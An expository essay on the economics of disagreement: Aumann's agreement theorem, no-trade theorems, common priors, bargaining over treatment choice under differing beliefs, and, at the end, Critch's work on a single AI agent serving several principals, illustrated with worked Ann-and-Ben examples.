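A fact is *common knowledge* if each person knows it, each knows that the others know it, each knows that the others know that, and so on. Geanakoplos (1992), in *Common Knowledge*, describes it as the limit of a chain of reasoning that may never end. Before Ann and Ben start talking, each knows that the other wants the bet, but this is not common knowledge. Ann thinks the actual report may be report 4. If it were, Ben would think it might be report 5, and Ann would refuse the bet if it were report 5.

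The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. This result is known as his agreement theorem.

To see why, suppose it is common knowledge that Ann's probability is q and Ben's is r. Let R be the set of all cases that a chain of "she thinks he may think" can reach. R consists of whole pieces of Ann's information, such as "3 or 4". In every one of those pieces Ann's probability must be q, or else it would not be common knowledge that it is q. Her probability over the whole of R is an average over the pieces:

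P(event | R) = sum over Ann's pieces of P(event | piece) × P(piece | R) = q.

R also consists of whole pieces of Ben's information, and the same calculation with those pieces gives r. Since Ann and Ben use the same P, q equals r.

So if Ann's probability is 70 percent and Ben's is 40, and both numbers are common knowledge, they cannot have started from the same prior, provided the theorem's other premises hold. Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* lists four premises that are easy to overlook. It must be common knowledge which prior the two people share, that both update by Bayes' rule, that anyone who knows something knows that they know it, and that nobody updates on a falsehood. Lederman constructs cases in which people share a prior and follow all the rules but still openly disagree because one of these facts isn't common knowledge.

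### The no-trade theorem

Aumann's theorem is about opinions, and Milgrom and Stokey's is about trades. They ask whether a grain trader who gets a private report on the crop, halfway through the growing season, should speculate on it. Their theorem has four main premises:

- Every trader is risk-averse or indifferent to risk.
- Before the private reports arrive, the traders' holdings are already Pareto optimal. No agreement that depends on the harvest could make one trader better off without hurting another.
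- The traders agree on how likely each report is if the harvest is good and how likely it is if the harvest is bad. Milgrom and Stokey call such beliefs *concordant*.
- When someone proposes a trade, it is common knowledge that the traders can carry it out and that each of them likes it at least as well as no trade.

Every trader is therefore indifferent between the trade and no trade. If they are all strictly risk-averse, they don't trade.

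The proof imagines a contract signed earlier. Suppose some trade did pass these tests and one trader strictly gained from it. Let R again be the set of cases that is common knowledge at that point. Before anyone received a report, the traders could have signed a contract to make this trade if R occurred and otherwise do nothing. Each of them would have accepted, because each likes the trade after every report they might receive within R. But then their original holdings were not Pareto optimal, which contradicts the second premise. (The contract depends on the reports as well as the harvest. Its average for each possible harvest depends on the harvest alone, and risk-averse traders with concordant beliefs like the average at least as well.)

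The economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian who wouldn't join any club that would have him as a member. Once the traders have nothing left to insure or exchange, their only reason to trade is to make a favorable bet, and the other side's willingness to take it suggests the bet is unfavorable.

The theorem doesn't require a common prior about the harvest. Traders may hold quite different opinions about it, provided they have already made all the trades that these opinions justify. Ann and Ben, for example, have already divided their 3,300 dollars of savings to suit their priors, with more for Ann if the mayor wins and more for Ben if the mayor loses. Suppose a newspaper then publishes a poll that they both think is twice as likely if the mayor is going to win as if the mayor is going to lose. Ann's probability of a win rises to 82 percent and Ben's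 to 57. The odds on the mayor have exactly doubled for both of them, so they still agree on how much an extra dollar after a win is worth relative to one after a loss, and they have no reason to change the division.

Ann and Ben would have a reason to trade again if they interpreted the poll differently. Milgrom and Stokey show that, after public news, people who start from a Pareto-optimal position will not trade again if and only if they agree on how much more likely the news is under one outcome than under another. If Ann trusts the newspaper and Ben thinks its polls are worthless, each new poll gives them another reason to bet.

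### When a common prior fails

The no-trade result also has a converse. When there are finitely many possible states of the world, there is a bet that everyone expects to gain from, whatever they have heard, if and only if no single prior could have produced everyone's present beliefs. Their wish to bet is then common knowledge. Morris (2020), in *No Trade and Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, traces the result to his 1991 doctoral thesis and to an argument that Robert Nau and Kevin McCardle had published a year earlier without spelling it out. Yossi Feinberg discovered it independently in his 1996 thesis, and Dov Samet gave a geometric proof in 1998.

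Samet's proof is easy to follow with two people and two states. Ben's 40 percent and Ann's 70 percent are points on a line from 0 to 100. Because they differ, a point between them, such as 55, can separate them. Any such point is a price for Ann's ticket at which both people want the bet. If the two probabilities are equal, no point separates them and there is no such bet.

With more states, the line becomes a space with more dimensions and the divider becomes a flat surface called a *separating hyperplane*. The numbers that describe this surface are the payments in the bet. With private information, each state must record what everyone has heard as well as who wins the election, and each person's point becomes a region. A person's prior must be a weighted average of the beliefs they might hold after receiving their information, so the region contains all such averages. If Ann's and Ben's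 regions overlap, any point in the overlap could have been their common prior. If they don't, some hyperplane separates them and gives a bet. For three or more people, Samet needed a more general version of this separation argument.

The theorem requires only that a common prior could have produced people's beliefs, which is sometimes true even when their actual priors differ. *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (Hellman and Pintér, 2024) gives an example with five states. One person thinks all five are equally likely. The other gives each of the first three a probability of 1/6 and each of the last two a probability of 1/4, and will learn only whether the state is among the first three or the last two. After that, the two priors lead to the same beliefs, because both people think the states within each group are equally likely. They disagree only about how likely each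 group was. They could have bet on that before the second person learned which group the state was in, but not afterwards.

*Common Priors and Markov Chains* (Samet 1996) gives another test for a common prior. One chain starts with Ann's probability that the mayor wins, followed by Ben's estimate of her probability, Ann's estimate of that estimate, and so on. Another starts with Ben's probability and alternates in the same way. A common prior exists if and only if, for every quantity they might estimate, all such chains converge to the same number. In the example of the five reports, Ann starts at 67 percent, Ben's estimate of her number is 59, and the chain continues towards 50. Ben starts at 33 percent, Ann's estimate of his number is 41, and that chain also converges to 50, their common prior. For the original Ann and Ben, who know each other's probabilities of 70 and 40 percent, one chain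 stays at 70 and the other at 40.

The two kinds of disagreement are harder to tell apart in a real conversation. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, considers an asset that is worth either one dollar or two. The owner gives the low value a probability of two thirds, so he values the asset at 1.33 dollars. A buyer gives the low value a probability of one third and values the asset at 1.67 dollars. If these numbers are common knowledge, both want to trade at 1.50 dollars, and further discussion will not change that.

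Lipman then shows how a common prior can produce the same opinions. The simplest version has four equally likely cases, and the asset is worth $1 in cases A and B and $2 in C and D. The owner can recognize only D, and the buyer can recognize only B. In case A, the owner thinks the asset is probably worth $1 and the buyer thinks it is probably worth $2, as before. But now the deal fails once both say yes, because the owner's yes rules out D and the buyer's yes rules out B, so both now value the asset at $1.50.

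By adding more cases, Lipman can match the original beliefs to any finite depth of "I know that you know". So if Ann and Ben both say yes for many rounds, that is decent evidence that their priors differ, but no fixed number of rounds proves it, because they might in principle still share a prior.

### Should reasonable people share a prior?

Aumann defended the common prior by arguing that "differences in probabilities should reflect differences in information only", as Lederman quotes him. On this view, if Ann and Ben had always had the same information and still assigned different probabilities, at least one of them would be making a mistake. Some philosophers similarly hold that a given body of evidence supports only one fully rational attitude to a claim, a position they call the Uniqueness Thesis.

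In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), the economist Robin Hanson considered what people should believe about where their priors came from. Suppose Ann learns that she is optimistic about mayors because of an accident of upbringing that could as easily have happened to Ben. Unless she believes the accident was connected with this mayor's chances, she has no reason to trust her own prior more than his. Hanson concluded that rational people who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same priors. They can have different priors only if they also disagree about how they came by them, and each must think their own prior came from a process that tracks the truth.

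Morris thought the strongest argument against the common prior came from ordinary life. In a passage that Lederman quotes from Morris's 1995 essay, he argues that if everyone had a common prior, people could not publicly disagree about anything, but apparently rational people do so all the time. Lederman's examples are scientists who have argued in print for decades and jurors who have sat through the same long trial. Lederman replies that the argument works only if all the hidden premises of Aumann's theorem hold, and in real life they may not. For example, the scientists may share a prior without having common knowledge that they do.

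Faruk Gul raised a different objection in 1998, to which Aumann published a reply. People are usually assumed to start with a prior and then receive information, but in many economic models they simply have their current beliefs, with no earlier stage. Morris describes a vigorous debate in the 1990s over what a "common prior" could mean in that situation. The converse theorem gives the phrase a meaning that doesn't depend on an earlier stage, because having a common prior is equivalent to there being no bet that everyone openly wants. But this doesn't explain why rational people's beliefs should have that property, which was Gul's complaint.

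Hanson's argument seems to me the harder one for a bettor to answer, because it applies even to someone who accepts that Savage's theory allows personal probabilities. But negotiators don't have to settle what perfectly rational people would believe. If their priors differ, they can base a bet on the difference, whether or not the priors ought to differ.

### When priors and information both differ

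Private information can spoil a trade that different priors would support. Suppose Ann's prior probability that the mayor will win is 70 percent, Ben's is 40 percent, and each knows the other's. Only Ann has seen a private poll. Both think such a poll is favorable 80 percent of the time if the mayor is going to win and 20 percent of the time if the mayor is going to lose.

| | Ann's probability of a win | Ben's probability of a win |
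|---|---|---|
| Without the poll | 70% | 40% |
| Knowing that the poll is favorable | 90% | 73% |
| Knowing that the poll is unfavorable | 37% | 14% |

At the old price of 55 dollars, Ann buys the ticket only if the poll is favorable. Ben can work this out, so he expects to pay out 73 dollars on it and refuses to sell. At 80 dollars, Ann still buys after a favorable poll, and she expects to gain about 10 dollars and Ben about 7.

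After an unfavorable poll, they get stuck. Ann will pay at most 37 dollars, but she would be even happier to pay that price after a favorable poll. Her offer therefore tells Ben nothing, he expects to pay 40 dollars, and he refuses. If she could show him the poll, they would both be glad to trade at 25. (Ben could also offer her a much smaller ticket at that rate, too small to tempt her away from the 80-dollar deal when she has good news.)

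Morris (1994), in *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information*, gives the general theory of such cases. He relates differences in priors to ex ante, interim and ex post efficiency, and derives necessary and sufficient conditions for no trade in different trading environments. Before any information arrives, the parties have a reason to trade if their priors differ about anything they can bet on. Once they hold private information, some of those differences no longer matter, as in the example with five states. Fewer still lead to trade when the parties can't check each other's information and a contract has to give them a reason to reveal it truthfully. Ann and Ben's failure to trade after the unfavorable poll is a small example of this last restriction.

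Gagnon-Bartsch asks what would happen if the two parties swapped their information. In his zero-sum model, they can write detailed contracts. If trade in one direction can produce a gain, it still can after the swap, and trade in the opposite direction is never acceptable to both, provided that they make full use of their disagreement.

Ann and Ben fit this pattern. Suppose it is now Ben who has seen the poll. He sells at 25 dollars only if the poll is unfavorable. Ann realizes this and puts the chance of a win at 37 percent, so she buys. She remains the buyer because she is still more optimistic than Ben.

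After a favorable poll, though, Ben puts the mayor's chances at 73 percent, while Ann, who hasn't seen the poll, puts them at 70. He might offer to buy a ticket from her for 71.50. If she ignores the reason for his offer, she expects to gain 1.50 and accepts. If she asks why a pessimist wants to bet on the mayor, she concludes that the poll was favorable, raises her estimate to 90 percent and refuses. Gagnon-Bartsch notes that people's failure to allow for what others know can explain trades that different priors alone cannot.

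### A no-trade theorem for different priors

Gizatulina and Hellman (2019), in *No trade and yes trade theorems for heterogeneous priors*, conclude that speculative trade is impossible even with different priors, as long as the parties' rationality is common knowledge. This is contrary to the common view that the no-trade theorem needs a common prior, and it seems to contradict the examples of Ann's ticket and the sale of Lipman's asset.

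These results most likely differ because they assume different starting positions. In Milgrom and Stokey's theorem, the parties have already made every trade that their priors justify, and new information gives them no reason to make another. Lipman's owner and buyer still have a trade to make, since the buyer values the asset more and the owner still has it. Hellman and Pintér also warn that "no trade" and "no betting" are not quite the same, and refer to Gizatulina and Hellman's paper for the difference. Two negotiators who have just met are usually in the position of Lipman's pair. Their priors can justify a trade now, but they shouldn't expect to trade again each time one of them receives new information.

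Gizatulina and Hellman add that trade becomes acceptable again if even one party sees a slight chance that the other is irrational. Neeman, in *Common Beliefs and the Existence of Speculative Trade*, had found that very small doubts of this kind are enough to undo Milgrom and Stokey's conclusion, and that the volume of trade can then be arbitrarily large. The example of the five reports shows why. Ann learns from Ben's yes only because she assumes that he has thought it through, so if he may just enjoy gambling, his yes is weaker evidence. Sonsino, however, found that small mistakes mostly leave Milgrom and Stokey's conclusion intact, perhaps because his bettors get repeated chances to back out.

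### Would I still want this bet after learning that you want it?

A negotiator can use this question as a test. Ben should imagine that Ann has already accepted, work out what she would have to know to do so, and then recalculate his own probability. If Ann has the private poll, a price of 55 dollars fails the test, because her acceptance would move his probability to 73 percent. A price of 80 dollars passes. The buyer of a drug company can apply the same test to an earn-out by asking how likely approval is, given that the owner has seen all the trial data and would agree to these terms.

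People often skip this step. In *On loss aversion, level-1 reasoning, and betting*, Erev, Gilat-Yihyie and colleagues (2015) studied betting games in which the players as a group were bound to lose money, and found that players still bet at a high rate, to their own detriment.

It also helps to ask the other side for their reasons. If Ann tells Ben about a poll he hasn't seen, he should move his probability towards hers and raise his price. If she mentions only things he already knew and has allowed for, her enthusiasm gives him no reason to change his mind, and he can sell her the ticket.

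## Parties who want the same thing but disagree about how to get it

Ann and Ben's cottage has a damp wall, and both just want it dry. Ann is 80 percent sure that the water comes in through the roof, while Ben is 80 percent sure that it rises from the ground. To each, the right repair is worth 1, leaving the wall alone is worth 0, and the wrong repair is worth −2 because it would seal the moisture in.

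Ann and Ben have nothing to trade, because there is only one wall and whatever happens to it is equally good or bad for both of them. Ann expects 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 from the roof repair and 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −1.4 from the ground repair. Ben expects the reverse. Each would therefore veto the repair the other prefers, and a coin toss between the two is worth −0.5 to both. So the wall stays damp, although each of them thinks one of the repairs would be an improvement.

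Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo call situations like this "hard choices" in *Bargaining over Treatment Choice under Disagreement* (2021). Their illustration is a choice between two new medical procedures, and the numbers here are invented. They had public policy in mind, where opponents often share a goal. For example, they cite a 2013 analysis by Durlauf, Fu and Navarro of whether capital punishment deters murder. It found that each execution either saved 20 lives or led to 60 more deaths, depending on which plausible statistical assumptions one made.

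Suppose Ann and Ben can borrow a moisture meter, and they agree that each reading points to the true cause with probability 0.7. Before they take a reading, Ben proposes that they make whichever repair it points to. This rule is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1 whether the cause is the roof or the ground, so both of them expect 0.1, which is better than leaving the wall damp.

Splitting the rule into its two halves shows what each of them concedes.

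| Part of the rule | Ann expects | Ben expects |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the roof if the reading points to the roof | 0.44 | −0.34 |
| Repair the ground if the reading points to the ground | −0.34 | 0.44 |
| Both parts together | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If either half were proposed alone, Ann or Ben would reject it. Ann accepts the half she dislikes partly because she thinks it probably won't apply. She thinks the reading will point to the roof with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62 percent, while Ben thinks the probability is 38 percent.

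### Each side expects the evidence to prove it right

*Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2021) proves that people expect evidence to move the opinion of someone who disagrees with them towards their own. Ann therefore expects the reading to move Ben's opinion towards hers. But nobody can expect evidence to move their own opinion in a particular direction. Bayes' rule implies that the average of a person's possible opinions after the evidence, weighted by how likely they think each one is, equals their current opinion. For Ann, who is at 80 percent for the roof, that average is also 80.

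| Evidence | Where Ann expects Ben's probability for the roof to end up, on average | Where Ben expects Ann's to end up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% |
| One reading | 27% | 73% |
| Three readings | 38% | 62% |
| Conclusive proof | 80% | 20% |

The theorem covers any finite number of possible states, as long as each state is a number, such as the cost of a repair. Write m_A for the average that Ann expects before any evidence and m_B for Ben's, and suppose that m_A is the lower. Then

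m_A ≤ Ann's forecast of Ben's average after a better test ≤ her forecast after a worse test ≤ m_B.

Ben's forecasts of Ann's average obey the mirror image of this. One test is better than another, in a sense due to the statistician David Blackwell, if adding random noise to its results could reproduce the results of the other. The theorem has three further conditions:

- Ann and Ben know each other's priors, and both give every state some probability.
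- The higher the state, the larger Ben's probability for it is relative to Ann's.
- Higher test results always favor higher states over lower ones. Statisticians call this the monotone likelihood ratio property.

With only two states, such as roof and ground, the last two conditions hold automatically.

In the easiest case to follow, a person's new average is a mixture of the old average and the test result, with weight k on the result. Ann expects the result to equal m_A on average, so she expects Ben's new average to be (1 − k)m_B + k·m_A, which lies between his old average and hers. A better test has a larger k, so she expects it to move him closer to her average.

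An example in Kartik and colleagues' appendix shows why the test results have to be in order. Suppose a repair may be cheap, moderate or expensive. Ann is nearly certain that it is cheap, and Ben is nearly certain that it is moderate or expensive. A test reveals only whether the cost is moderate. Ann expects the result "not moderate", which would lead Ben to conclude that the repair is expensive, so she expects the test to move his view further from hers.

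When the conditions do hold, both sides also expect their disagreement to shrink, and to shrink more with a better test. An unlucky result can still widen it. If Ann were 95 percent confident in the roof and Ben 60 percent, a single reading that pointed to the ground would lower their confidence to 89 and 39 percent, and the gap would grow from 35 to 50 percentage points.

People who share a goal but disagree about how to reach it have a motive to gather evidence that people with opposed goals may lack. Hirsch (2016), in *Experimentation and Persuasion in Political Organizations*, models a superior and a subordinate who want the same result but disagree about which policy will achieve it. The superior often lets the subordinate try his preferred policy, because the subordinate will work harder at it and both will learn from the outcome. In other work, Hirsch concludes that disagreements over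 beliefs should lead to more experiments than disagreements over goals. *Slow persuasion* (2019) similarly studies a planner who controls how much the public learns. If the planner and the public differ only in their priors, and information is valuable, a sufficiently patient planner provides all of it, whatever the priors are.

### Agreeing on a rule or waiting for the reading

In Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo's model, a group of experts has to choose a *treatment*, which can be a medical procedure, a law or a repair. The right choice depends on an unknown state, or theory, θ. Before the choice takes effect, everyone sees the same data, or signal, s. The experts share one utility function and agree on how likely each signal is under each theory, but they have different priors over the theories and know each other's priors. Since they openly disagree, Aumann's theorem rules out a common prior.

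The experts choose a treatment using Nash's bargaining solution, and if they don't reach an agreement, the status quo continues. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo compare two possible times for the bargaining.

In *ex ante* bargaining, the experts agree on a rule t before they see the data. The rule assigns a treatment to each possible signal. Gᵢ(t) is the gain over the status quo that expert i expects from the rule, given their own prior. The experts pick the rule with the largest product G₁(t) × G₂(t) × … × Gₙ(t).

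In *interim* bargaining, the experts see the signal first, update their beliefs and then bargain over a single treatment. They maximize the same kind of product, but using their posteriors. They don't have to plan for data that never arrives, so this procedure is more natural and, Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo argue, often the only realistic one.

Ann and Ben's example is symmetrical, so an ex ante agreement gives both the same expected gain. The best such agreement maximizes the average of their two expectations, which is what someone who thought the roof and the ground equally likely would expect. That person would find a repair worthwhile if its chance of being right exceeded 2/3, or odds of 2 to 1. One reading has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 ÷ 0.3 = 2.33, so it moves that person from even odds to 2.33 to 1, which is enough.

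Now suppose that they take the reading first, and it points to the roof. Ben's probability for the roof rises from 20 to 37 percent. He expects −0.89 from the roof repair and vetoes it. He also expects −0.11 from his own favorite, the ground repair, so he would now rather leave the wall alone. To agree to the roof repair he too needs odds better than 2 to 1, but he starts from 1 to 4, so the likelihood ratio L must satisfy

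L × 1/4 > 2, which means L > 8.

In general, if the right treatment gains α, the wrong one loses β, and each expert assigns probability p to the theory they favor, the agreed rule is to act when the likelihood ratio exceeds β/α. Interim bargaining requires the ratio to exceed (β/α) × p/(1 − p).

Each reading multiplies the likelihood ratio by 7/3 if it points to the roof and divides it by 7/3 if it points to the ground. A lead of one reading gives a ratio of 2.33, a lead of two gives 5.44 and a lead of three gives 12.7. Under the agreed rule, the parties therefore act on any majority, while under interim bargaining they leave the wall alone until one cause leads by three. The table shows each procedure's average value, which is the same whether the cause is the roof or the ground.

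| Number of readings | Ann and Ben agree on a rule first | They bargain after the readings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.310 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.352 | 0.289 |
| 4 | 0.484 | 0.224 |
| 5 | 0.511 | 0.467 |

With three readings, the majority is right 78.4 percent of the time, so the agreed rule is worth 0.784 − 2 × 0.216 = 0.352. If they bargain afterwards, they act only when all three readings match. They make the right repair with probability 0.343 and the wrong one with probability 0.027, so bargaining afterwards is worth 0.343 − 2 × 0.027 = 0.289.

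The fourth reading makes interim bargaining worse. Ann and Ben both consent after three matching readings, but if the fourth disagrees, the lead falls to two and one of them withdraws consent. If the first three readings split two to one, a fourth can raise the lead only to two, which is still too small for both to consent. They would do better to discard the fourth reading, whatever the cause of the damp.

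The more firmly the parties disagree, the more evidence interim bargaining requires, while the agreed rule stays the same. If each party is 95 percent sure, the likelihood ratio must exceed 38, which takes a lead of five readings. At 99 percent, it must exceed 198, which takes a lead of seven.

Parties can settle some disagreements without gathering evidence. Suppose the loss from the wrong repair were only 0.1. Ann would then expect 0.78 from the roof repair and 0.12 from the ground repair, so she would accept either, and so would Ben. Nash's solution would choose an even mixture of the two, worth 0.45 to each of them. Ann and Ben would have to toss a coin because they have only one wall, but a health service could give each treatment to half of its patients.

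### The Nash planner

Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo show that the experts' bargain is the choice that one imaginary person, the "Nash planner", would make. The planner has the experts' shared utility function and a compromise belief:

π(θ) = m₁p₁(θ) + m₂p₂(θ) + … + mₙpₙ(θ), with mᵢ = c ÷ Gᵢ.

Here pᵢ(θ) is expert i's probability for theory θ, Gᵢ is expert i's expected gain from the agreed rule, and c makes the weights add up to 1. An expert who expects to gain less gets a larger weight. If Ann expected a gain of 3 and Ben a gain of 1, her weight would be 1/4 and his 3/4. If Ann put the probability of the roof at 80 percent and Ben put it at 20, the compromise would be 35 percent.

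The formula follows from Nash's product. Maximizing a product is the same as maximizing the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a small increase in Gᵢ raises its logarithm by that increase divided by Gᵢ. Suppose the experts change the rule so that its payoff rises by a tiny amount ε if θ is true. Since they have the same utility function, expert i's expected gain rises by pᵢ(θ)ε, and the sum of logarithms rises by ε times the sum of pᵢ(θ) ÷ Gᵢ over all the experts. Dividing the latter sum for each θ by a common constant gives the probabilities in the formula. Each expert's weight is one divided by that expert's gain, as in the weights that reproduced Bill and Jack's barter. Because the utility function is shared, weighting a person's expected utility amounts to weighting that person's beliefs.

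Any sensible compromise between people who share tastes must be an average of this kind. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) recounts a 2016 result for people who each hold a range of probabilities. If the group respects every unanimous preference of people with the same tastes, its probabilities must lie within the span of its members' probabilities, which in the paper's example runs from 20 to 80 percent. Nash's solution picks one point in that span, using the payoffs and the status quo as well as the beliefs. Statisticians who average competing models, by contrast, usually set the weights without regard to what is at stake.

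When a signal arrives, the planner updates the compromise belief by Bayes' rule. This is equivalent to updating each expert's belief separately and changing the weights:

m₁(s) ÷ m₂(s) = (p₁(s) ÷ p₂(s)) × (m₁ ÷ m₂).

The fraction p₁(s) ÷ p₂(s) is the Bayes factor, so the expert who gave the signal the higher probability gains weight. Ann and Ben start with equal weights and a compromise probability of 50 percent. After one reading that points to the roof, the Bayes factor is 0.62 ÷ 0.38, and the weights become 62 and 38 percent. Ann's probability is now 90.3 percent and Ben's is 36.8 percent, so their weighted average is 70 percent. Updating the original 50 percent directly also gives 70 percent. Since 70 percent is more than 2/3, they repair the roof.

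In interim bargaining, the weights depend on what each expert expects to gain at that moment, and the Bayes factor no longer appears in them. Suppose three readings have all pointed to the roof. Ann now thinks there is a 98 percent chance that the roof is the problem and expects a gain of 0.94 from repairing it, while Ben puts the chance at 76 percent and expects a gain of 0.28.

| After three readings that point to the roof | Ann's weight | Ben's weight | Compromise probability for the roof |
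|---|---|---|---|
| They agreed on a rule beforehand | 76% | 24% | 93% |
| They bargain now | 23% | 77% | 81% |

Ann predicted the readings better, so her influence grows under the agreed rule. When they bargain afterwards, Ben gets most of the influence because he still doubts the repair.

### Inertia and waste

A group that bargains after seeing the evidence reacts to it too weakly, a tendency Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo call inertia. They prove it for any number of experts under four assumptions: there are two states, at least two experts have different priors, the signal is informative, and the experts can choose from a smooth range of treatments in which each further step towards the best treatment for one state reduces the payoff in the other by a larger amount.

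Suppose Ann and Ben can split a repair budget, which gives them a smooth range of options instead of just three. A plan yields x if the roof is the cause and y if the ground is, and they can choose any plan with x² + y² no larger than 1. Spending everything on the roof gives (1, 0), an even split gives (0.71, 0.71), and doing nothing gives (0, 0). Their beliefs and the meter are as before.

After a reading that points to the roof, the agreed rule gives (0.92, 0.39), which a person who was 70 percent sure of the roof would choose. Interim bargaining leads to (0.84, 0.54), which a person who was 61 percent sure would choose. After a reading that points to the ground, the results are reversed. On average, the agreed rule yields 0.762 in either state and interim bargaining yields 0.751. Without a meter the parties would have had 0.707, so bargaining after the reading loses about a fifth of the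 reading's value. Inertia loses much less here than with the all-or-nothing repairs, where it wasted the whole value of one reading.

Their other result under these assumptions is that interim bargaining is always *inadmissible*, meaning that some other available rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. This is a stronger criticism than "not Pareto optimal" because it doesn't depend on anyone's probabilities, so it holds whoever turns out to be right about the damp.

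The proof uses the classic statistical theorem that, in effect, an admissible rule must be the best one for a person with some single prior. For such a person, the odds on the roof after a roof reading are (7/3)², or 5.44, times the odds after a ground reading. In the budget example, the interim compromise is 61 percent after a roof reading and 39 percent after a ground reading. Those odds differ by a factor of only 2.4, so no single prior could produce both choices.

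The results are weaker when there are more than two possible states. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo's general theorem covers two experts and any finite number of states. They again assume a smooth range of treatments, and also that the experts still disagree after every signal and that both gain something from any treatment they might settle on. The measure of disagreement is the highest Bayes factor that any signal produces divided by the lowest. For Ann and Ben with one reading, these factors are 0.62 ÷ 0.38 and 0.38 ÷ 0.62, which gives a ratio of 2.66. If this ratio is large enough, interim bargaining is not Pareto optimal ex ante, so some other rule would have given both experts a higher expected utility.

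The proof builds such a rule out of concessions. The new rule moves the treatment a little towards what Ann wants after the signal to which she gave the highest probability relative to Ben's, and a little towards what Ben wants after the signal to which he gave the highest probability relative to hers. Each concedes in a case that the other considers more probable, as in an ordinary conditional agreement, even though they have no money or goods to exchange. Any disagreement is enough if Ann has more than half the weight in the interim bargain after one signal and less than half after another, as in the budget example. But if the signals are so strong that the experts nearly agree afterwards, interim bargaining can be efficient.

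### Both right or both wrong

In an online appendix, Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo describe the agreed rule in the hard-choices example as a bet. Ann bets that the reading will point to the roof, and Ben bets that it will point to the ground. (They also claim that Ann must consider her reading more than β/α times as likely as his, which would be twice as likely here. The ratio is only 62 to 38, so the claim is too strong, though she does think her reading the likelier one.)

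With Ann's 55-dollar ticket on the mayor, one of them always wins what the other loses, but with the meter they gain 1 together if it is right and lose 2 together if it is wrong. If the roof is the cause, the rule is worth 0.1 to both, so Ben benefits from it even though he was mistaken about the damp. An onlooker who trusts the meter would recommend the rule whether or not they think the roof is the cause.

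Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo present this as an answer to the common view that trade based on different beliefs is harmful, and I think they are right about hard choices. The general theorem supports the claim less fully, because with more than two states it guarantees only that both experts expect to gain. The gain in every state also depends on using evidence about the damp, so Ann and Ben would do no better by letting the mayor's election choose the repair than by tossing a coin.

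The theorems assume that everyone has the same utility function. Nash's solution still applies when utilities differ, but it can no longer be described as the choice of a planner with a single compromise belief. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo suspect that inertia and inadmissibility would remain, though they haven't proved it.

### What can go wrong

If both experts are dogmatic, meaning completely certain, interim bargaining never leaves the status quo, because p/(1 − p) is infinite and no number of readings will persuade either side. The agreed rule still works, however. If Ben is certain about the ground, he expects the meter to confirm his view 70 percent of the time, so the rule is still worth 0.1 to him. It works without changing Ann's mind, as long as she keeps to it.

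The evidence may also be too weak. If the meter were right only half the time, following it would be worth −0.5, the same as tossing a coin. A single reading is worth following only if it is right more than two thirds of the time. Several weaker readings can still help. At 60 percent reliability, acting only when two readings match is worth 0.36 − 2 × 0.16 = 0.04. If the meter were perfect, Ann and Ben would not need an agreement beforehand, because both would believe it and choose the right repair anyway.

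They also have to agree on what the evidence means. Suppose Ben thinks that the meter is broken and points to the roof whatever the cause. He then believes the rule will always select the roof repair, so he expects −1.4 from it. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo note that their model can handle such disputes by treating "the ground is the cause and the meter is broken" as a separate theory. But if that theory is true, the rule always produces the wrong repair, so it no longer benefits both of them in every state.

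Finally, the rule needs enforcement. After a reading that points to the roof, Ben expects to lose 0.89 by keeping his word, so he would like to reopen the discussion. If he can, Ann has no reason to expect the agreed repair, and they are back to interim bargaining. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo mention that such commitments exist in research, where journals and federal agencies increasingly hold researchers to a plan of analysis that they wrote before seeing the data.

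A member who can't overturn a rule may be able to leave instead. In *Experimentation in Endogenous Organizations*, Gieczewski and Kosterina (2023) study groups that decide how long to continue an experiment while people are free to join or quit. In an earlier version, they assume that members share an objective and differ only in their priors. Bad results make everyone more pessimistic, but they also drive out the members with the most doubts. The enthusiasts who remain may then continue the experiment for too long, in some cases forever, even as evidence against it accumulates.

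## One agent acting for several principals: why priorities must shift with the evidence

Ann and Ben's agreements have so far depended on one election or a few moisture readings. An agent that works for them for years will make new observations every day, and they may have disagreed beforehand about how likely any of these were. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, showed that for such an agent's policy to be Pareto optimal, it must give more weight, as observations come in, to the wishes of the principal whose beliefs predicted them better.

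The mathematician Andrew Critch was thinking of machines, such as a household robot bought by a couple, or a powerful AI system that two nations could build together instead of racing to build one each. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, apply the same result to anything that follows a policy, including a corporation. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested it on a small simulated agent.

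### What the principals share and where they differ

Each principal describes the agent's task as a *partially observable Markov decision process*. The description lists the possible states of the world and the agent's possible actions and observations. It gives the probability that an action leads from one state to another, the probability of each observation in each state, and the principal's utility for each whole sequence of states. "Partially observable" means that the agent may get only a camera image, say, rather than the true state of the house. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the agent's action.

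Ann's description and Ben's must have the same actions, possible observations and number of steps, because one policy has to work in both. Everything else can differ, and Ben's may even include states, such as a haunted attic, that Ann's doesn't.

The agent remembers its whole history of observations and actions. Ann and Ben choose its policy before it starts and then leave it alone.

Critch and Russell also assume that the principals' priors are common knowledge when they choose the policy, and describe this assumption as critical. It means that neither Ann nor Ben has to worry, as Ben did about the private poll, that the other's offer reveals something new.

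### Betting on the color of a cake

All three papers use the same example, with Alice and Bob renamed Ann and Ben here. A robot will soon receive a cake, which it can give to Ann, give to Ben, or split equally between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the color, but Ann is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red and Ben is 90 percent sure that it will be green.

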